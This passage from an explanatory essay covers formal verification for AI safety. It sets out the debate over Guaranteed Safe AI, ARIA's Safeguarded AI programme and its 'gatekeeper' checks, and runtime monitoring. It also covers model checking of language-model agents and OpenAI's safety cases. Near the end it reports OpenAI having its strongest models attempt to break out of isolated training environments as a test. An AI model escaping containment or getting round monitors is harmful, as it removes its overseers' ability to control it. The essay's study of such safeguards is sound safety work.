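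Dickson expects the gap to be wider for the threats that worry people most. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on the limits of current simulations. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software, and likes formal verification. But he argues that proving safety relative to a world model only moves the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

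Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model has to be sound but not precise, and that soundness is easier to achieve. For example, a model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating the whole body. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, a loss she accepts.

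Interval MDPs apply this idea to probabilities, and their bounds can likewise be sound but too loose to use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what they will do. If that set includes carrying parts into the robot's path at any moment, the maximum probability of harm may be close to 1. Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann in the comments that it is "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible for the systems in question. He also complained that advocates defend the approach's feasibility only for closed, well-understood domains, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees.

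Dalrymple and colleagues give two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex. The first is that any AI powerful enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This is the weaker reply, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate along only one path that works, while a safety proof has to cover every path. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them.

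Ammann also proposes monitoring the system during use and switching to a safe backup if observations depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. However, the guarantee depends on premises, and a monitor can test some of them. If the arm's true breakage rate is 0.001, the probability of five or more breakages in 1,000 moves is only about 0.4%, so five would be a good reason to stop. Monitoring of this kind works for frequent, minor harm. When a single failure would be a catastrophe, the warning comes too late unless the monitor can detect a harmless sign beforehand.

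Steve Omohundro, another co-author, argued instead in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be provably safe. Another commenter agreed that this can work for protecting a program against attacks, but not for showing that the program is harmless to everything else. A sequence of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, and no specification can list every such effect. This objection again concerns the premise about capturing the harm. Omohundro responded by changing the goal to protecting infrastructure against AI attacks, which leaves that difficulty unsolved.

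By the end of the exchange, the two sides agree on much. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other areas with a solid scientific basis. The two sides still disagree about how much securing such areas can reduce the danger from advanced AI.

The proposal's later history supports the same conclusion. Dalrymple set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One of its original aims was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which checks proposed actions against a model and a specification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected, so the programme would expand its general verification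 tools instead of training specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann (2026) adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA did not attribute these changes to the critics' arguments. Still, software is the area where a formal model can come closest to the thing it describes. Ammann also writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. Hatfield-Dodds had made much the same point about where the difficulty lies.

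### Language-model agents and safety cases in 2026

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking to agents built on large language models. Its tool takes a task written in PRISM's language, describes each state to the language model in words, and asks for an action. Like COOL-MC, it then checks a pCTL property on the states that the resulting policy can reach. The language models did worse at these tasks than agents trained by reinforcement learning. The method assumes that the language model's choice depends only on the current state, whereas most language-model agents keep a record of what they have done.

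Outside such tasks, the checker has no model with known probabilities. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two systems that learn a model. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain, with statistical bounds on the estimation error, and AgentGuard learns an MDP while the agent runs. None of the studies included in the survey checks pCTL properties of an agent's plans in the way PRISM would. The survey proposes doing this with a Markov chain learned from records of past behaviour, for properties such as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01". This would apply pCTL directly to agents, but the chain would describe past behaviour, and a new version of the agent or a new kind of task could change the probabilities.

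AI companies' safety arguments rely mostly on other evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover only training. They centre on alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

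In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments. These measures provide relevant evidence for the premise that an agent has only the modelled actions, although failed escape attempts cannot prove that no route exists. OpenAI also avoids relying on any single safeguard, which helps only to the extent that the safeguards don't fail for the same reason.

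Under the September guidelines, somebody from another team must look for weaknesses in each safety case and write a dissent, and any senior reviewer can veto the training run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. If a new finding might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect. For the robot arm, such a finding could be a breakage rate above the assumed interval, or a batch of parts made of a different material.
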